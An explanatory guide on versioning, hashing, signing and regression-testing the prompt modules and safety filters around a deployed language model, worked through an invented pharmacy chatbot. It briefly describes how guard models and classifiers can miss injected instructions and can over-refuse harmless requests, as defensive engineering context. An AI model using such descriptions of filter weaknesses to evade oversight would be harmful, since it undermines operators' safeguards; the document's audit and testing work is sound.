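# Versioning, Hashing and Auditing the Prompts and Safety Filters Around a Language Model

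## The rules a deployed model is given, and why they are versioned separately

A large language model is a program that continues text. Its behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called weights, which a developer sets during training and normally leaves fixed while the model is in use. A company that builds a product on the model adds instructions, which the model receives along with the user's message, and filters, which inspect the model's input and output. Both are separate from the weights and act as rules for the product. They define what the assistant is for, what it may discuss, which tools it can use, and which answers must not reach a customer.

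These rules are ordinary text and software, so a company can manage them the way programmers manage source code, with numbered versions, a record of each edit and a way to restore earlier versions, but many do not. *Promptware Engineering* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites Tafreshipour and colleagues, who found that developers of real-world projects documented only 21.9% of their prompt changes.

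### From a message to a reply

In an invented example, an online pharmacy's website has a chat assistant that runs on a model rented from a developer. The pharmacy controls six parts around the model. Four are prompt modules, which are separately stored pieces of the text that the model receives. The other two are guards, which are checks outside the main model that inspect, block or alter inputs, outputs or tool calls. A guard may be a few lines of code, a trained classifier, or a second language model that applies a written policy.

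| Part | Kind | Content |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Role | prompt module | "You are the assistant of an online pharmacy. You help customers with orders and general questions about products." |
| Medicines rule | prompt module | "Do not suggest or confirm a dose. Refer questions about doses to the pharmacist." |
| Tone rule | prompt module | "Be brief and friendly. Answer the customer's question in the first sentence." |
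| Order-lookup tool description | prompt module | "Returns the contents, status and delivery date of an order. Use it when the customer gives an order number." |
| Input filter | guard | A trained classifier that scores each message for attempts to get prescription medicines without a prescription, and blocks it above a set threshold |
| Output filter | guard | A second model with a written policy on dosage advice; it checks each draft reply and can replace it with a fixed referral to the pharmacist |

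A customer types, "Where is order 4471, and can I take two of the tablets at once?" The input filter scores the message and lets it through. The pharmacy's software then builds the assembled prompt, the exact text the model receives, by joining the four modules in a fixed order, filling in variables such as the date, and adding the earlier conversation and the new message. The model first outputs a request to use the order-lookup tool. The software runs the lookup, appends the result to the text and calls the model again, which then drafts a reply. If the output filter detects advice about taking two tablets in the draft, the customer gets the fixed referral instead.

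The assembled prompt usually holds more than the company wrote. Anthropic's documentation page *Define tools* shows the template its service fills in when a request includes tools. The template has four parts, in this order: formatting instructions, tool definitions, the customer company's system prompt and the tool configuration. *Configuration, Not Conscience* (Patsakis, Argyropoulos and Alepis, 2026) describes the system prompt as the standing instruction layer a model receives before any user turn. Anthropic's documentation also calls detailed descriptions by far the most important factor in how well tools perform. That is a good reason to treat the order-lookup description as a rule rather than a technical detail, since an edit to it can change when the model looks up an order.

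In *PLLuM* (2025), a project that built a family of Polish language models, a proxy called Guard sits between the user and the model. It filters every request and every response, independently of each other. When a response fails a check, Guard can return a fixed text, or it can send the model an internal repair prompt, then check and deliver the revised answer. The user may therefore see a different response from the one the model first produced, and anyone who later wants to explain that response needs both versions.

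*Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) states that most production systems handle safety with separate guard models on inputs and outputs. It criticizes this arrangement because an external guard has access only to text, so a malicious instruction hidden in the input may already have taken effect inside the model by the time an output filter examines the response. For the same reason, a guard's records can include the text and the verdict, but nothing about the model's internal computation.

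A request can end in four ways along this path: the input filter blocks it, the model refuses it, the output filter blocks the draft, or the user gets an answer. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) counted all four for a filter named Jev. With no filter, the model answered 349 of 520 requests from AdvBench, a set of harmful prompts. With Jev on the input at a threshold of 0.50, it answered 2. But refusals of harmless requests from a second test set, XSTest, rose from 3 to 27 out of 250 (1.2% to 10.8%). The filter blocked 24 of those 27, and the model refused the other 3. The 27 might look alike to a user, and only a record of which component stopped each request would show an engineer that the part to change is the filter rather than the prompt.

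### Rules in the weights and rules supplied at run time

Besides the pharmacy's six parts, the model has behaviour that its developer trained into it, so it will probably decline to help poison someone whether or not the pharmacy's prompt mentions poison. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026), which maps how companies build AI products, places the tuning of a model's behaviour to preferences in the training layer. It places prompts, guardrail filtering, document retrieval and tool calls in a layer of integration and inference (running the finished model). Rules in the two layers may have the same wording, but they differ in what people can do with them afterwards.

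Guard models are the clearest example, because the same job can be done by a model that learns the policy in training or by one that reads it as input. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that developers of a conventional safety classifier write a policy, label thousands of examples under it and train the classifier on them. The classifier infers a boundary from the examples and never receives the policy text, so changing the policy means retraining. The gpt-oss-safeguard models instead take the policy and the content to judge as inputs and return a verdict with their reasoning, so an edit to the policy applies from the next verdict. OpenAI says an internal tool of the same design lets it update policies in production faster than it could retrain a classifier, but gives no figure for either.

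For the main model, the nearest thing to a readable copy of the trained rules is a document such as OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how the company wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) states that the spec is usually written to describe behaviour zero to three months ahead of the present. Training may lag behind the text, can teach behaviour that contradicts it, and cannot cover every situation. A model may also give the right outputs in training for reasons that lead it to behave wrongly elsewhere. The document therefore describes intended behaviour, which may differ from what the weights encode. With a prompt module, the engineer reads the same words the model receives, though the model may not follow them.

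Text can also be compared line by line with a diff, which lists the lines added or removed between two copies. Anthropic publishes core system prompts for its Claude apps, and *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics* (Willison, 2026) describes loading them into git, the standard tool for tracking changes to source code. The diff between the prompts for Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 showed a long new section on song lyrics, and a reader can see what it forbids without any training in machine learning. Comparing the two models' weights would produce an enormous list of changed numbers, with no labels to show which ones relate to song lyrics.

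Separately versioned rules are also easier to reverse. The pharmacy can restore yesterday's medicines rule without changing the other five parts. Developers can version weights too. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), an account of further training on the DeepSeek-V4 models, identifies each set of weights by a manifest file stored with them and a record of the training that led to them. A developer with such records can reload an older set, but this undoes every change made by later training, including the wanted ones. There is no general way to remove a single rule from the weights.

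Run-time rules also have drawbacks. OpenAI has observed that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, and that reasoning from a policy takes time and computing power. In some of its launches, safety reasoning used as much as 16% of all the compute. Instructions in a prompt also add computation, since the model has to process them with every request.

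Developers therefore seem to move rules between the prompt and training. *comparing system prompts across claude versions* (2025) describes "hot-fixes" in Claude 3.7's prompt, which were short instructions for handling well-known traps such as counting the letter R in "strawberry". Claude 4.0's prompt had none of them, yet the newer model still answered the strawberry question correctly. The post attributes this to training, which is a plausible guess from outside the company. It would make sense to move such rules, since a prompt suits a rule that is new, urgent or specific to one business, while training suits a rule that every user of the model will need for years. The pharmacy's rule on doses belongs in the prompt simply because the pharmacy has no access to the training.

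Storing the rules apart from the application's code speeds up changes further. *A Practical Guide for Designing, Developing, and Deploying Production-Grade Agentic AI Workflows* (2025) describes a system whose developers keep all prompts in a dedicated repository, from which the software loads them at run time. Policy staff and subject experts can then edit the wording without touching the code. The team can review an edit, pin the system to a chosen version or return to an older one without redeploying the application. At the pharmacy, the pharmacist who knows why a sentence about doses is dangerous can propose the change herself.

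Rules of this kind can be stored and edited separately from the model, but their effect depends on it. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, found that one of them, OpenCode, chooses among nine base prompts according to the model's identifier, with separate texts for Claude, GPT and Gemini models. Its developers would have little reason to maintain nine texts if one worked equally well everywhere. One model might follow the pharmacy's medicines rule more strictly than another, and the rule's effect may also depend on the tone rule beside it. The rule's version number therefore identifies its text but not the resulting behaviour.

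### The terms of record-keeping

A version is a fixed copy of a part, with a name or number that never refers to anything else. Editing version 7 of the medicines rule creates version 8 and leaves version 7 unchanged. *From Prompt Engineering to Programmatic Prompting* (2026) gives a sample file for a prompt that summarises support tickets. The file contains the prompt text, an identifier, the version number 7, the team that owns the prompt, the model it runs on and the tests it has to pass. One test requires it to do no worse than version 6.

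Version numbers depend on people's discipline, since a hurried engineer can change a word and forget to change the number. A hash function removes that dependence by turning any sequence of bytes, whether one sentence or a whole library, into a short output of fixed length, called a digest. The same bytes always give the same digest, and with a good hash function even a tiny change gives a completely different one. Under SHA-256, a widely used function with 64-character digests, the digest of "hello" begins 2cf24dba and that of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to find two different texts with the same SHA-256 digest, so matching digests are very strong evidence that two texts are identical, though they don't measure the quality of the text.

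A configuration is everything that shapes a reply apart from the user's input: the modules and their order, the guards and their thresholds, the model's identifier, and sampling settings such as temperature, which controls how random the choice of words is. Some authors call most of this the harness. A log is a record that software writes as events happen, such as an entry for each reply listing the versions in use. In an audit, someone inside or outside the company examines such records to check whether what happened matches what the company claims or requires. Rollback means returning live traffic to an earlier configuration.

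### What a record has to answer

Suppose a customer complains to the pharmacy about a reply she received three weeks ago. A good record should let the staff answer three questions.

A model's name does not identify the rules that were in force for a given reply. In the scheme that *SLAI T-Rex* describes, the name under which a server offers a model identifies only the point of access, and the server can run successive versions of the weights under that name. Prompts can also change while the name stays the same, and Willison notes that Claude Haiku 4.5 has one published prompt from October 2025 and another from January 2026. Anthropic's *System prompts* adds that updates to the prompts in its apps do not apply to its programming interface, so the same model can run under different rules in the two places on the same day. The pharmacy therefore needs a log entry for each reply that records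 the versions of all six parts, the filter's threshold, the model identifier and the settings. According to *Prompts for Public-Sector LLMs Should Be Governed as Commons* (2026), existing prompt repositories typically lack audit logs that link an output to the exact prompt version.

The record of each rule change should include the evidence for it, as well as who made it and when. If the tone rule changed the day before a complaint, the staff will want to know what problem the edit was meant to solve, who approved it, which tests it passed and with which model. An entry with only a name, a date and the note "improved tone" leaves out this information.

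The pharmacy can restore the earlier text if it kept every old version and knows which ones ran together. To restore the earlier behaviour, the model that ran three weeks ago must also still be available. When a company rents its model, the developer decides whether to keep offering it.

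## Dividing the rules into parts and giving each version a hash

A pharmacy that wants to log the version of each of its rules must first decide what counts as one rule. The six parts of the example are already separate, but a prompt often begins as a single block of text that several people edit. Chen and colleagues use the word promptware for software in which prompts in ordinary language do some of what code would otherwise do. They describe promptware engineering as applying established software engineering methods to those prompts, and dividing a program into modules is one of the oldest of these methods. They call their framework largely theoretical and have not tried it on real projects, so the evidence for dividing a prompt has to come from what happens when people edit one.

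### Where one rule ends and the next begins

Suppose the pharmacy kept its role statement, medicines rule and tone rule in one file. If the marketing manager rewrote the tone rule, the whole file would get a new version number, and the pharmacist would have to reread it to check that the sentences about doses had not changed. The file's history would also mix style changes with changes to medical policy. With a separate file for each rule, the pharmacist can see at once that her rule has not changed.

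A passage should be its own module if it has a different owner from the text around it, changes for a different reason, or needs different tests. The two sentences of the medicines rule belong in one module because the pharmacist owns both, a new dosage policy would affect both, and the same test questions cover both.

Some parts of a prompt change far more often than others. *Prompting in the Wild* (Tafreshipour, Almeida and colleagues, 2024) classified 1,262 prompt changes in 243 open-source projects. Of the edits that affected a specific component of a prompt, 60.4% affected the instructions and constraints on how to do the task. Only 3.2% affected the role statement, and two edits in the whole sample affected the statement of the task. A role statement in its own module would therefore keep the same version for long periods while the rules around it changed.

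One drawback of splitting the rules is that contradictions become harder to notice. In one of the projects, a prompt specified code in chunks of 400 lines and ended with a request for the next 400 lines. A developer changed the first number to 150 but left the second as it was. Both sentences were in the same prompt, and the mistake would have been even harder to catch with only one of them on screen. The pharmacy's rules have a milder conflict. Under the tone rule, the assistant should answer the customer's question in the first sentence, which is bad advice when the question is about a dose, but each rule looks sensible in its own file.

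Another drawback of dividing a prompt is that nobody may ever read the whole thing. Tafreshipour and colleagues drew their sample from PromptSet, an existing collection of 61,448 prompts, and found that many entries were fragments of a few words, because developers had stored the pieces in separate variables that their programs joined only when calling the model. The researchers discarded every entry of fewer than 15 words. A reviewer who opens a company's modules one at a time also sees only fragments, so the company needs a tool that prints the joined prompt, with sample values filled in, for every proposed edit.

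More modules also mean more files to maintain. *Understanding Prompt Management in GitHub Repositories* (Li, Masri and colleagues, 2025) examined 92 public repositories that hold only prompts. About half stored one prompt per file, and the rest stored several. Keeping one prompt per file makes each prompt easier to reuse and its author easier to credit, but the number of files grows quickly. Of the 20 repositories that served a working application, 80% used single-prompt files. The study counted whole prompts, but the same trade-off applies to parts of prompts.

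It also found that 2,507 of the 24,800 prompts (10.1%) were exact duplicates. If the pharmacy copied its medicines rule into the prompts of three assistants, a correction to one copy would leave the other two wrong. A shared module avoids this, but then one edit changes all three assistants, so all three need testing.

### What to keep with each part

The text of a rule rarely explains why it is there or who may change it. Li and colleagues recommend storing such facts as structured metadata that software can read. Only 5 of the 67 general prompt collections in their sample credited authors in any form. For the medicines rule, the record might look like this:

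| Field | Invented entry for the medicines rule |
| --- | --- |
| Owner | Chief pharmacist |
| Purpose | Keep the assistant from giving or confirming a dose |
| Source policy | Company policy on dosage advice, section 3 |
| Target model | The dated name of each model on which the rule passed its tests |
| Tests | 80 questions about doses; 40 ordinary questions about orders |
| Review date | 1 March 2027 |

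The source policy field matters because several parts often apply the same company policy. The medicines rule, the output filter's written policy and the fixed referral to the pharmacist all apply the policy on dosage advice. If the company changes that policy, someone can search for "section 3" to find all three parts instead of having to remember them.

The record should name the target model because developers sometimes write a rule to suit one model's behavior. Tafreshipour and colleagues quote a commit message for such an edit, "adjust prompt for gpt-4-turbo". Chen and colleagues propose that each prompt version should list its compatibility requirements, as a program lists the versions of the libraries it needs. On the review date, the owner can delete the rule if the failure that prompted it no longer occurs.

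The pharmacy should keep this record alongside the prompt text, but in a separate file or field. If the owner's name were hashed with the rule, replacing the chief pharmacist would change the rule's hash even though the model would receive the same words.

### Three kinds of guard

The text in a prompt module's file is the rule the model receives. This is not true of guards, so a company that versions the wrong file can have a complete history of a document that has no effect.

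| Kind of guard | Where the rule is | What identifies a version | When an edit takes effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Code | In the program and any word lists it reads | Digests of the code and lists, versions of its libraries | When the company deploys the new code |
| Model that reads a policy | In text that the model receives with each item | Digest of the policy, the model's identity, its settings | At the next check |
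| Trained classifier | In the classifier's weights | Digest of the weights, the threshold | After retraining and deployment |

A guard written in code might search each draft reply for a number followed by "mg" or "tablets". Its behaviour is easy to predict and reproduce, but it would miss "take a couple of them". The word list needs a version as much as the program does, because adding "capsules" to it changes which replies the guard blocks.

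*Policy-as-Prompt* (Palla, Redondo García and colleagues, 2025) describes moderation by a model that reads a written policy, as OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard models do. According to the *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard*, by OpenAI and the online safety group ROOST, the policy goes into the system message and the item to check goes into the user message. The system message can also set the model's reasoning effort to low, medium or high. An engineer who hashed only the policy document would miss a change from high to low, which could alter the verdict on a difficult case.

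The guide recommends a fixed layout for the policy: instructions, definitions, criteria for what does and does not break the rule, and examples near the boundary. Each rule can have an identifier, such as "H2.f", which the model returns with its verdict. If the pharmacy numbered the sentences of its dosage policy, an engineer could look up the sentence the guard cited when it blocked a reply. However, the citation is the model's own account of its decision, and another sentence may have influenced the decision more.

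In early tests, policies of 400 to 600 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word) worked best, although the models gave reasonable results with policies of about 10,000 tokens. Adding more policies to the same prompt lowered accuracy by a small but meaningful amount. A pharmacy with one policy on doses and another on privacy therefore has a reason to run two separate checks, each with its own version, even though this takes more computation.

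Several guards can also work in sequence. For topics such as biology and self-harm, OpenAI first uses small, fast classifiers to select relevant content, then has its internal reasoning model apply the written policy. If the classifiers miss a reply, the reasoning model never checks it against the policy, so knowing the policy's version is not enough to explain why a harmful reply got through.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes how Anthropic trains classifiers from a written constitution, which defines categories of harmful and permissible content. Developers write the constitution, generate synthetic training examples from it, and train one classifier for inputs and another for outputs. They also use large collections of harmless inputs and outputs to reduce false alarms. The constitution makes the classifiers easier to update, because developers can generate new examples from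 the revised text. But an edit doesn't affect the running classifiers until developers have generated those examples, trained new versions and deployed them.

If the developers revised the constitution on Monday and deployed a retrained classifier on Friday, every verdict in between would follow the old rules. A log entry for Wednesday should therefore give the threshold and the digest of the weights. The training record can list the constitution, the training data and the training program. The pharmacy's input filter is also a classifier trained this way, so rewriting its definition of an attempt to get medicines without a prescription would have no immediate effect, but changing its threshold would take effect immediately.

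### How developers record prompt changes

Most evidence about current practice comes from public repositories. Programmers who use Git save their work in commits, each containing edits to one or more files and a short message about them. Tafreshipour and colleagues followed prompts up to August 2024 in Python projects with at least ten contributors and six months of development. Of the 931 commit messages in their data, 204 mentioned a prompt change, which is the 21.9% that Chen and colleagues cite. Of those 204, 142 contained only a phrase such as "Update prompts" or "Tweak prompts". The other 62, less than 7% of all the messages, included some detail about what changed or why.

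The true share may be somewhat higher, because the language model that picked out the 204 messages could have missed others, and developers may have explained some edits in review discussions instead. About 60% of the commits that changed a prompt also added a feature to the program, and developers write the messages for such commits about the feature, which helps explain why the prompt edits go unmentioned. This is a reason to commit prompt edits separately.

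Some undocumented edits do damage. The researchers used a language model to flag 205 changes that might have introduced a contradiction, and two of the researchers confirmed 15 after reading the texts. In one, a developer changed an instruction from buying films to watching them but kept the action tag for buying. Fifteen out of 1,262 changes is a low rate, but it excludes any contradictions the model did not flag, and a single contradiction in a rule about doses could matter a great deal.

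*A Study of Cursorrules Files in GitHub Open Source Projects* (Sun, Akhoundali and colleagues, 2026) later found similar habits in 12,110 files of standing instructions for the AI assistant in Cursor, a code editor. Of these files, 95.8% had a single contributor, and 67.3% had never changed since their creation. Only 19.4% of the commits that modified an existing file changed nothing else. One file specified one style for naming components and, further down, a different one. Most of the projects were small and had a single maintainer, so the figures are weak evidence about companies with a review process.

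It is also uncertain whether careful management is worth the effort. Villamizar, Fischbach and colleagues (2025), in *Prompts as Software Engineering Artifacts*, surveyed 74 software professionals, of whom 11% regularly reused prompts and 46% never did. They list the balance of effort and benefit as an open question and note practitioners' concerns about over-engineering. But the survey covered prompts that professionals use in their own programming. An owner, a test set and a review date would be wasted on a prompt that one person types once. The pharmacy's medicines rule, however, applies to every customer, and filling in its six fields takes a few minutes.

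Another difficulty is deciding which edits are too small to record. Palla and colleagues point out that documenting every minor change adds unnecessary work, while documenting too few makes it hard to follow how enforcement has shifted. They propose a "prompt genealogy", which would record changes to structure, formatting and phrasing, with the reason for each. Hashing can automate much of that work, because software can detect and store every change, down to a comma, so people only have to supply the reason.

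### Git or a registry

The pharmacy can keep its prompts in Git with the application's code, or in a registry, which stores fixed versions of the prompts for the application to fetch while it runs.

hamel.dev's *How should I version and manage prompts?* (2025) argues for Git, because a team can then version, review and deploy prompts together with the code that uses them. Suppose the pharmacy's engineers extend the order-lookup tool so that it accepts an email address as well as an order number. With Git, the new code and the new tool description go live in the same release. With the description in a registry, the model might ask for a lookup by email before the software can perform one. The post also notes that prompt management tools cannot easily run an application's own code, which makes it hard to test a prompt with the tools and documents it will have in use. To the objection that Git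 is only for programmers, its author replies that he worked at GitHub with lawyers and accountants who used its web and desktop interfaces effectively.

Langfuse, which sells a prompt registry, makes the opposite case in *How to organize, version, and test hundreds of prompts*. It argues that a configuration file works for ten prompts but not for several hundred that engineers, product managers and subject experts all edit. Each save in its registry creates a version that nobody can alter, which includes the prompt text, model name, temperature and tool definitions. A product manager can release a new wording by moving a label to it, and running applications pick it up within about a minute by default. The application can attach the prompt's version to its record of each reply, which Git does not do by itself. Some of the more expensive plans include an audit log that shows who made each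 change and the complete text before and after.

Two features of the Langfuse registry can make its version numbers unreliable. One prompt can include another by referring to either a fixed version or a movable label. If it uses a label, the included text changes whenever someone moves the label, but the version number of the prompt that includes it stays the same. Developers can also build a backup prompt into the application for times when it cannot reach the registry. Langfuse does not link this backup to the replies generated from it, so the backup needs its own version and log entry.

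For six parts and a handful of editors, Git is probably enough, and it keeps tool descriptions in sync with code. A company with hundreds of prompts and daily edits by people who do not program would gain more from a registry. It is also possible to use both. Langfuse can copy each version to a Git repository, although applications still take their prompts from the registry. In either case, a classifier's weights, which can run to gigabytes, are usually stored elsewhere. The pharmacy therefore needs a way to identify files that does not depend on where they are stored.

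### Turning a rule into bytes

A digest identifies a version of a rule, but it depends on every byte, and two files that look alike on a screen can hold different bytes. The letter é can be one character, which takes two bytes in the UTF-8 encoding, or a plain e followed by an accent, which takes three. Unix systems mark the end of a line with one byte and Windows with two. On Windows, some Git settings convert line endings when Git copies files out of a repository, so two engineers with the same commit could compute different digests for the same medicines rule.

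The same settings can also be written in several ways in a structured file, and each variant has a different digest. In JSON, a common format for named values, "model" can come before or after "temperature", and the temperature can be written as 0.5 or 0.50, without changing the meaning.

A canonical form removes these accidental differences by allowing only one way to write each artefact. The pharmacy could require UTF-8 with é as a single character, one-byte line endings and exactly one line break at the end of each text file. For settings files, it could require alphabetical keys, no optional spaces and a single way of writing each number. The JSON Canonicalization Scheme, a public specification from 2020, defines these rules for JSON, so a company does not have to write its own.

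The pharmacy's software should apply these rules when someone saves a module, then test, hash and send exactly the saved bytes. Changes to blank lines, capitals or bullet points should change the digest, even if they look trivial, because the model receives them and may respond to them.

Palla and colleagues at Spotify gave GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, several versions of the same moderation policy with minimal differences in meaning, and tested each on 2,115 playlist requests that moderators had labelled. Average accuracy was 78.90% for a version with altered punctuation and 78.97% for a more concise one, a difference well within chance. Yet the two versions led to different decisions on some of the same requests. Putting the policy into XML, YAML or JSON instead of plain text also changed accuracy. Newer models may be less sensitive, but nobody can assume that a particular edit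 is harmless without testing it. A digest that ignored the edit would hide it from anyone looking for the cause of a change in decisions.

Tool descriptions are often JSON, and the model's provider inserts them into the text that the model receives, so a different order of keys may produce a different prompt. If the pharmacy sorts the keys before hashing, it should also send the sorted form. Otherwise, it should leave the order alone and hash what it sends.

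### The manifest

Once every part has a canonical form, the software computes a SHA-256 digest for each. These parts are the role statement (h1), the medicines rule (h2), the tone rule (h3), the order-lookup description (h4), the input filter's weights (h5) and the output filter's written policy (h6). Two other files also affect what a customer reads: the fixed referral to the pharmacist (h7) and the code that joins the modules and fills in variables (h8).

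These eight digests leave out the order of the modules, the threshold, the models' names and the sampling settings. A manifest brings everything together in one file. The names, numbers and settings below are invented, and the symbols stand in for real digests:

```
{
  "assembly_code": "h8",
  "guards": [
    {"name": "input filter", "threshold": 0.5, "version": 3, "weights": "h5"},
    {"fixed_reply": "h7", "model": "guard-model-2026-06-10",
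     "name": "output filter", "policy": "h6", "reasoning": "high", "version": 6}
  ],
  "main_model": "main-model-2026-08-14",
  "modules": [
    {"digest": "h1", "name": "role", "version": 2},
    {"digest": "h2", "name": "medicines rule", "version": 8},
    {"digest": "h3", "name": "tone rule", "version": 5},
    {"digest": "h4", "name": "order-lookup description", "version": 4}
  ],
  "sampling": {"max_output_tokens": 400, "temperature": 0.3}
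}
```

The keys are in alphabetical order, as the canonical form requires, and the canonical file would also drop the line breaks and extra spaces. Canonicalisation does not reorder lists, so the list of modules keeps the order in which the software joins them. Finally, the software hashes the canonical manifest to produce H, a single value that identifies the whole configuration.

| Change | Effect on the digests of the parts | Effect on H |
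| --- | --- | --- |
| Someone adds a comma to the tone rule | h3 changes | Changes |
| An engineer raises the threshold from 0.5 to 0.6 | None | Changes |
| The medicines rule and tone rule swap places | None | Changes |
| The pharmacy puts the earlier manifest back | The earlier values return | The earlier value returns |

When the customer complains about a three-week-old reply, the staff look up its log entry, which contains H. They find the manifest stored under H, hash it again and check that the result is H. The manifest lists h2 for the medicines rule, so they fetch the file stored under h2 and check its hash in the same way. If both hashes match, the file contains the medicines rule that the manifest listed, since changing even one character would have caused a mismatch. Someone able to replace the file, the manifest and the log entry together could still make the hashes match, which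 is why some companies also chain their log entries with hashes.

The main model is the weakest entry in the manifest because the pharmacy rents it, cannot hash its weights, and has to rely on a name. Providers often offer both an alias, such as gpt-4o, which they can redirect to a newer model, and a dated name, such as gpt-4o-2024-11-20, for one fixed release. Using the dated name is called pinning. *Specification and Detection of LLM Code Smells* (Mahmoudi, Chenail-Larcher and colleagues, 2025) reports an automated scan of 200 open-source systems, which found that 72 (36%) called a model by an alias alone. In 73 systems, the code did not set the temperature, leaving it at a default that differs between providers and can change over time.

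The researchers manually checked 23 of the tool's alerts about aliases and found that 22 were correct. They did not estimate how many cases the tool missed, so the real share may be higher. If the manifest lists an alias, H could stay the same for months while the model behind the name changes. A dated name is better, but it depends on the provider keeping its promise not to change that release. With an open-weight guard such as gpt-oss-safeguard, a company can download the weights, hash them and put the digest in the manifest instead of a name.

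### Templates and assembled prompts

The pharmacy's modules form a template, and the software fills in the template's gaps to make the assembled prompt for each call to the model. On a day with ten thousand messages, the pharmacy might have one value of H but ten thousand different assembled prompts.

Staff can use H to find every reply that the same configuration produced. The digest of an assembled prompt identifies the text behind one reply and can confirm that a stored copy of that text is intact. Because a hash function cannot be reversed, the pharmacy must keep either the text itself or everything needed to rebuild it. The invented customer's order question involves two assembled prompts, one before the order lookup and one that includes its result, and each has its own digest.

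Tafreshipour and colleagues encountered this difference when they tried to test the effects of prompt changes. They could run tests in only 7 of the 101 projects with documented changes. Many of the others had no tests for the code that used the model. Prompts also often contained variables whose values came from users, databases or outside services, so the researchers could not rebuild the full text.

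To make a run repeatable, Chen and colleagues recommend storing the prompt's template and examples, the model version and sampling settings, and the conversation history with any intermediate tool results. Even then, the same input may produce a different reply, because words are chosen partly at random. If the pharmacy rents the model, it can hash only the request it sends, and the provider may add its own text before the request reaches the model.

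### Version numbers and digests

Rules still need version numbers alongside digests. People can remember "version 8 of the medicines rule" and see that it came after version 7, but they can't tell from two digests which text is older or how much the texts differ. Comparing digests shows when someone has edited a rule without changing its number. It also shows when two versions are identical, as when someone restores the text of version 5 and saves it as version 9. The same comparison would also have found every exact duplicate that Li and colleagues counted, but it would have missed any near-duplicate, even one that differed by a single character.

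Chen and colleagues suggest applying the principles of semantic versioning to prompts, so that the version number shows the size of a change. In ordinary software, going from 2.4.1 to 2.4.2 means a small fix, while going to 3.0.0 means that other programs may stop working. For a prompt, the number can record only how much the editor expects an edit to matter. Changing the punctuation in Palla and colleagues' experiment would have counted as a small fix, yet it changed individual decisions. A team could still use the numbers as a guide to how much human review an edit needs, provided that it runs the tests on even the smallest change.

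### What a matching digest proves

Matching digests show only that two texts have the same bytes. Digests don't capture meaning, so "Do not suggest a dose" and "Never suggest a dose" have unrelated digests, although a pharmacist would read them the same way.

Anyone can compute a digest, so h2 is not evidence that the chief pharmacist wrote or approved the medicines rule. A digital signature can provide some of that evidence. The pharmacist holds a private key, a secret number that only she should have, and everyone else can have the matching public key. After reviewing a configuration, she signs H with her private key. Release software can then check the signature with the public key and reject any configuration without a valid one. Because H depends on every part, the signature would not be valid for a new configuration in which any rule or threshold had changed.

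The signature shows only that someone with access to the private key signed H. The key's owner may not have read the rules first, and a thief with her key could produce equally valid signatures. An old configuration also keeps its valid signature after the company withdraws it, so the release software needs a separate record of which configuration is current.

Some tools use a simpler method in which the sender and receiver share one secret key. Langfuse, for example, marks its notices of prompt changes with HMAC, which combines the key with a hash. The receiver can tell that a notice came from someone with the key. But the receiver could have made the same mark, so the notice would not convince an outside auditor who suspected the receiver of forging it.

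Publishing digests can also reveal secret text that is easy to guess. Suppose the pharmacy keeps its prompt secret but publishes the digest of each module, so that it can later prove what its rules were. One module is a single sentence forbidding the assistant to mention a certain competitor. An outsider could combine ten thousand company names with a hundred likely wordings and hash all million sentences in seconds on an ordinary computer, and a match with the published digest would reveal the rule. The same attack works on the digest of an assembled prompt if everything in it is known except an order number.

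A random salt prevents this. The software generates 32 random bytes, r, puts them in front of the text and publishes SHA-256(r + text), where the plus sign means joining the two. An outsider who guesses the sentence cannot confirm it without also guessing r, which has 2^256 possible values. The pharmacy must keep r secret until an auditor needs to check the rule, because publishing it beside the digest, as some descriptions of password storage might suggest, would let outsiders test their guesses. For the audit, the pharmacy hands over r and the text, and the auditor repeats the calculation. The pharmacy cannot substitute a more favorable rule, because it has no practical way to find another text and salt with the same digest.

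Salting protects only the published digest, and anyone who can open the repository can still read the text. Sun and colleagues found instruction files that contained links to private workspaces, and one that gave "banana" as the default key for signing login tokens. A registry or repository keeps old versions, so a key deleted from the latest version remains in the history. Prompt modules should therefore never contain keys or passwords.

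A digest also doesn't prove that a configuration was live. The pharmacy's software could write H into the log while a server that had missed the last update was still sending the previous tone rule. To reduce that risk, the server should compute the digests from the bytes it is about to send, rather than copy H from a settings file. An outsider would still have to trust that the server runs the software the pharmacy claims.

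## Testing and approving a change

Suppose the pharmacy's assistant keeps sending customers to the pharmacist when they only want to know how many tablets they ordered. The model apparently treats any question about a number of tablets as one about a dose. An engineer proposes version 9 of the medicines rule, which adds the sentence "You may say how many tablets an order contains." No one can tell from the new version's digest what the assistant will say to a customer who ordered 20 tablets for ten days and asks whether that means two a day.

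The pharmacy needs a regression gate, a test that a change must pass before release. It checks that the change makes the improvement the editor wants and that behaviour that was already correct remains so. Langfuse's *Prompt CI/CD* warns that a wording change made for one complaint can break ten other behaviours, and that nothing in the edit reveals this. The "ten" is rhetorical, but researchers have measured a worse case.

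### From an edit to a decision

The engineer submits a text comparison of versions 8 and 9 and a reason for the edit, such as links to the conversations in which the assistant wouldn't count tablets. The testers also use the reason to see what the edit is supposed to improve. The chief pharmacist reviews the edit because she owns the rule. She should read the new sentence inside the assembled prompt, where it comes just before the tone rule's instruction to answer in the first sentence.

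The intended effect needs its own tests, perhaps 40 questions about the contents of orders. These are best written before the edit and run on version 8, since a question that version 8 already handles well can't show that version 9 helps. A second set tests behaviour that was already correct, using the 80 dose questions listed in the rule's record and questions about deliveries, returns and products. Langfuse suggests drawing some of these from production records, so that every incident becomes a permanent test case.

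Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, show what can happen without the second set. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 an invented law on certifying spacecraft, full of exceptions to exceptions, and 68 scenarios to decide. It got 61 right and wrongly rejected the other 7. A new prompt meant to fix this fault cut the wrongful rejections to 4, but the model also approved 20 scenarios it should have rejected, and its score fell to 44. A test of wrongful rejections alone would have shown an improvement. The three work for Aethis, a company whose rule engine competes with language models at this task, but the same trade-off is plausible for any rule with exceptions, including version 9 of the medicines rule.

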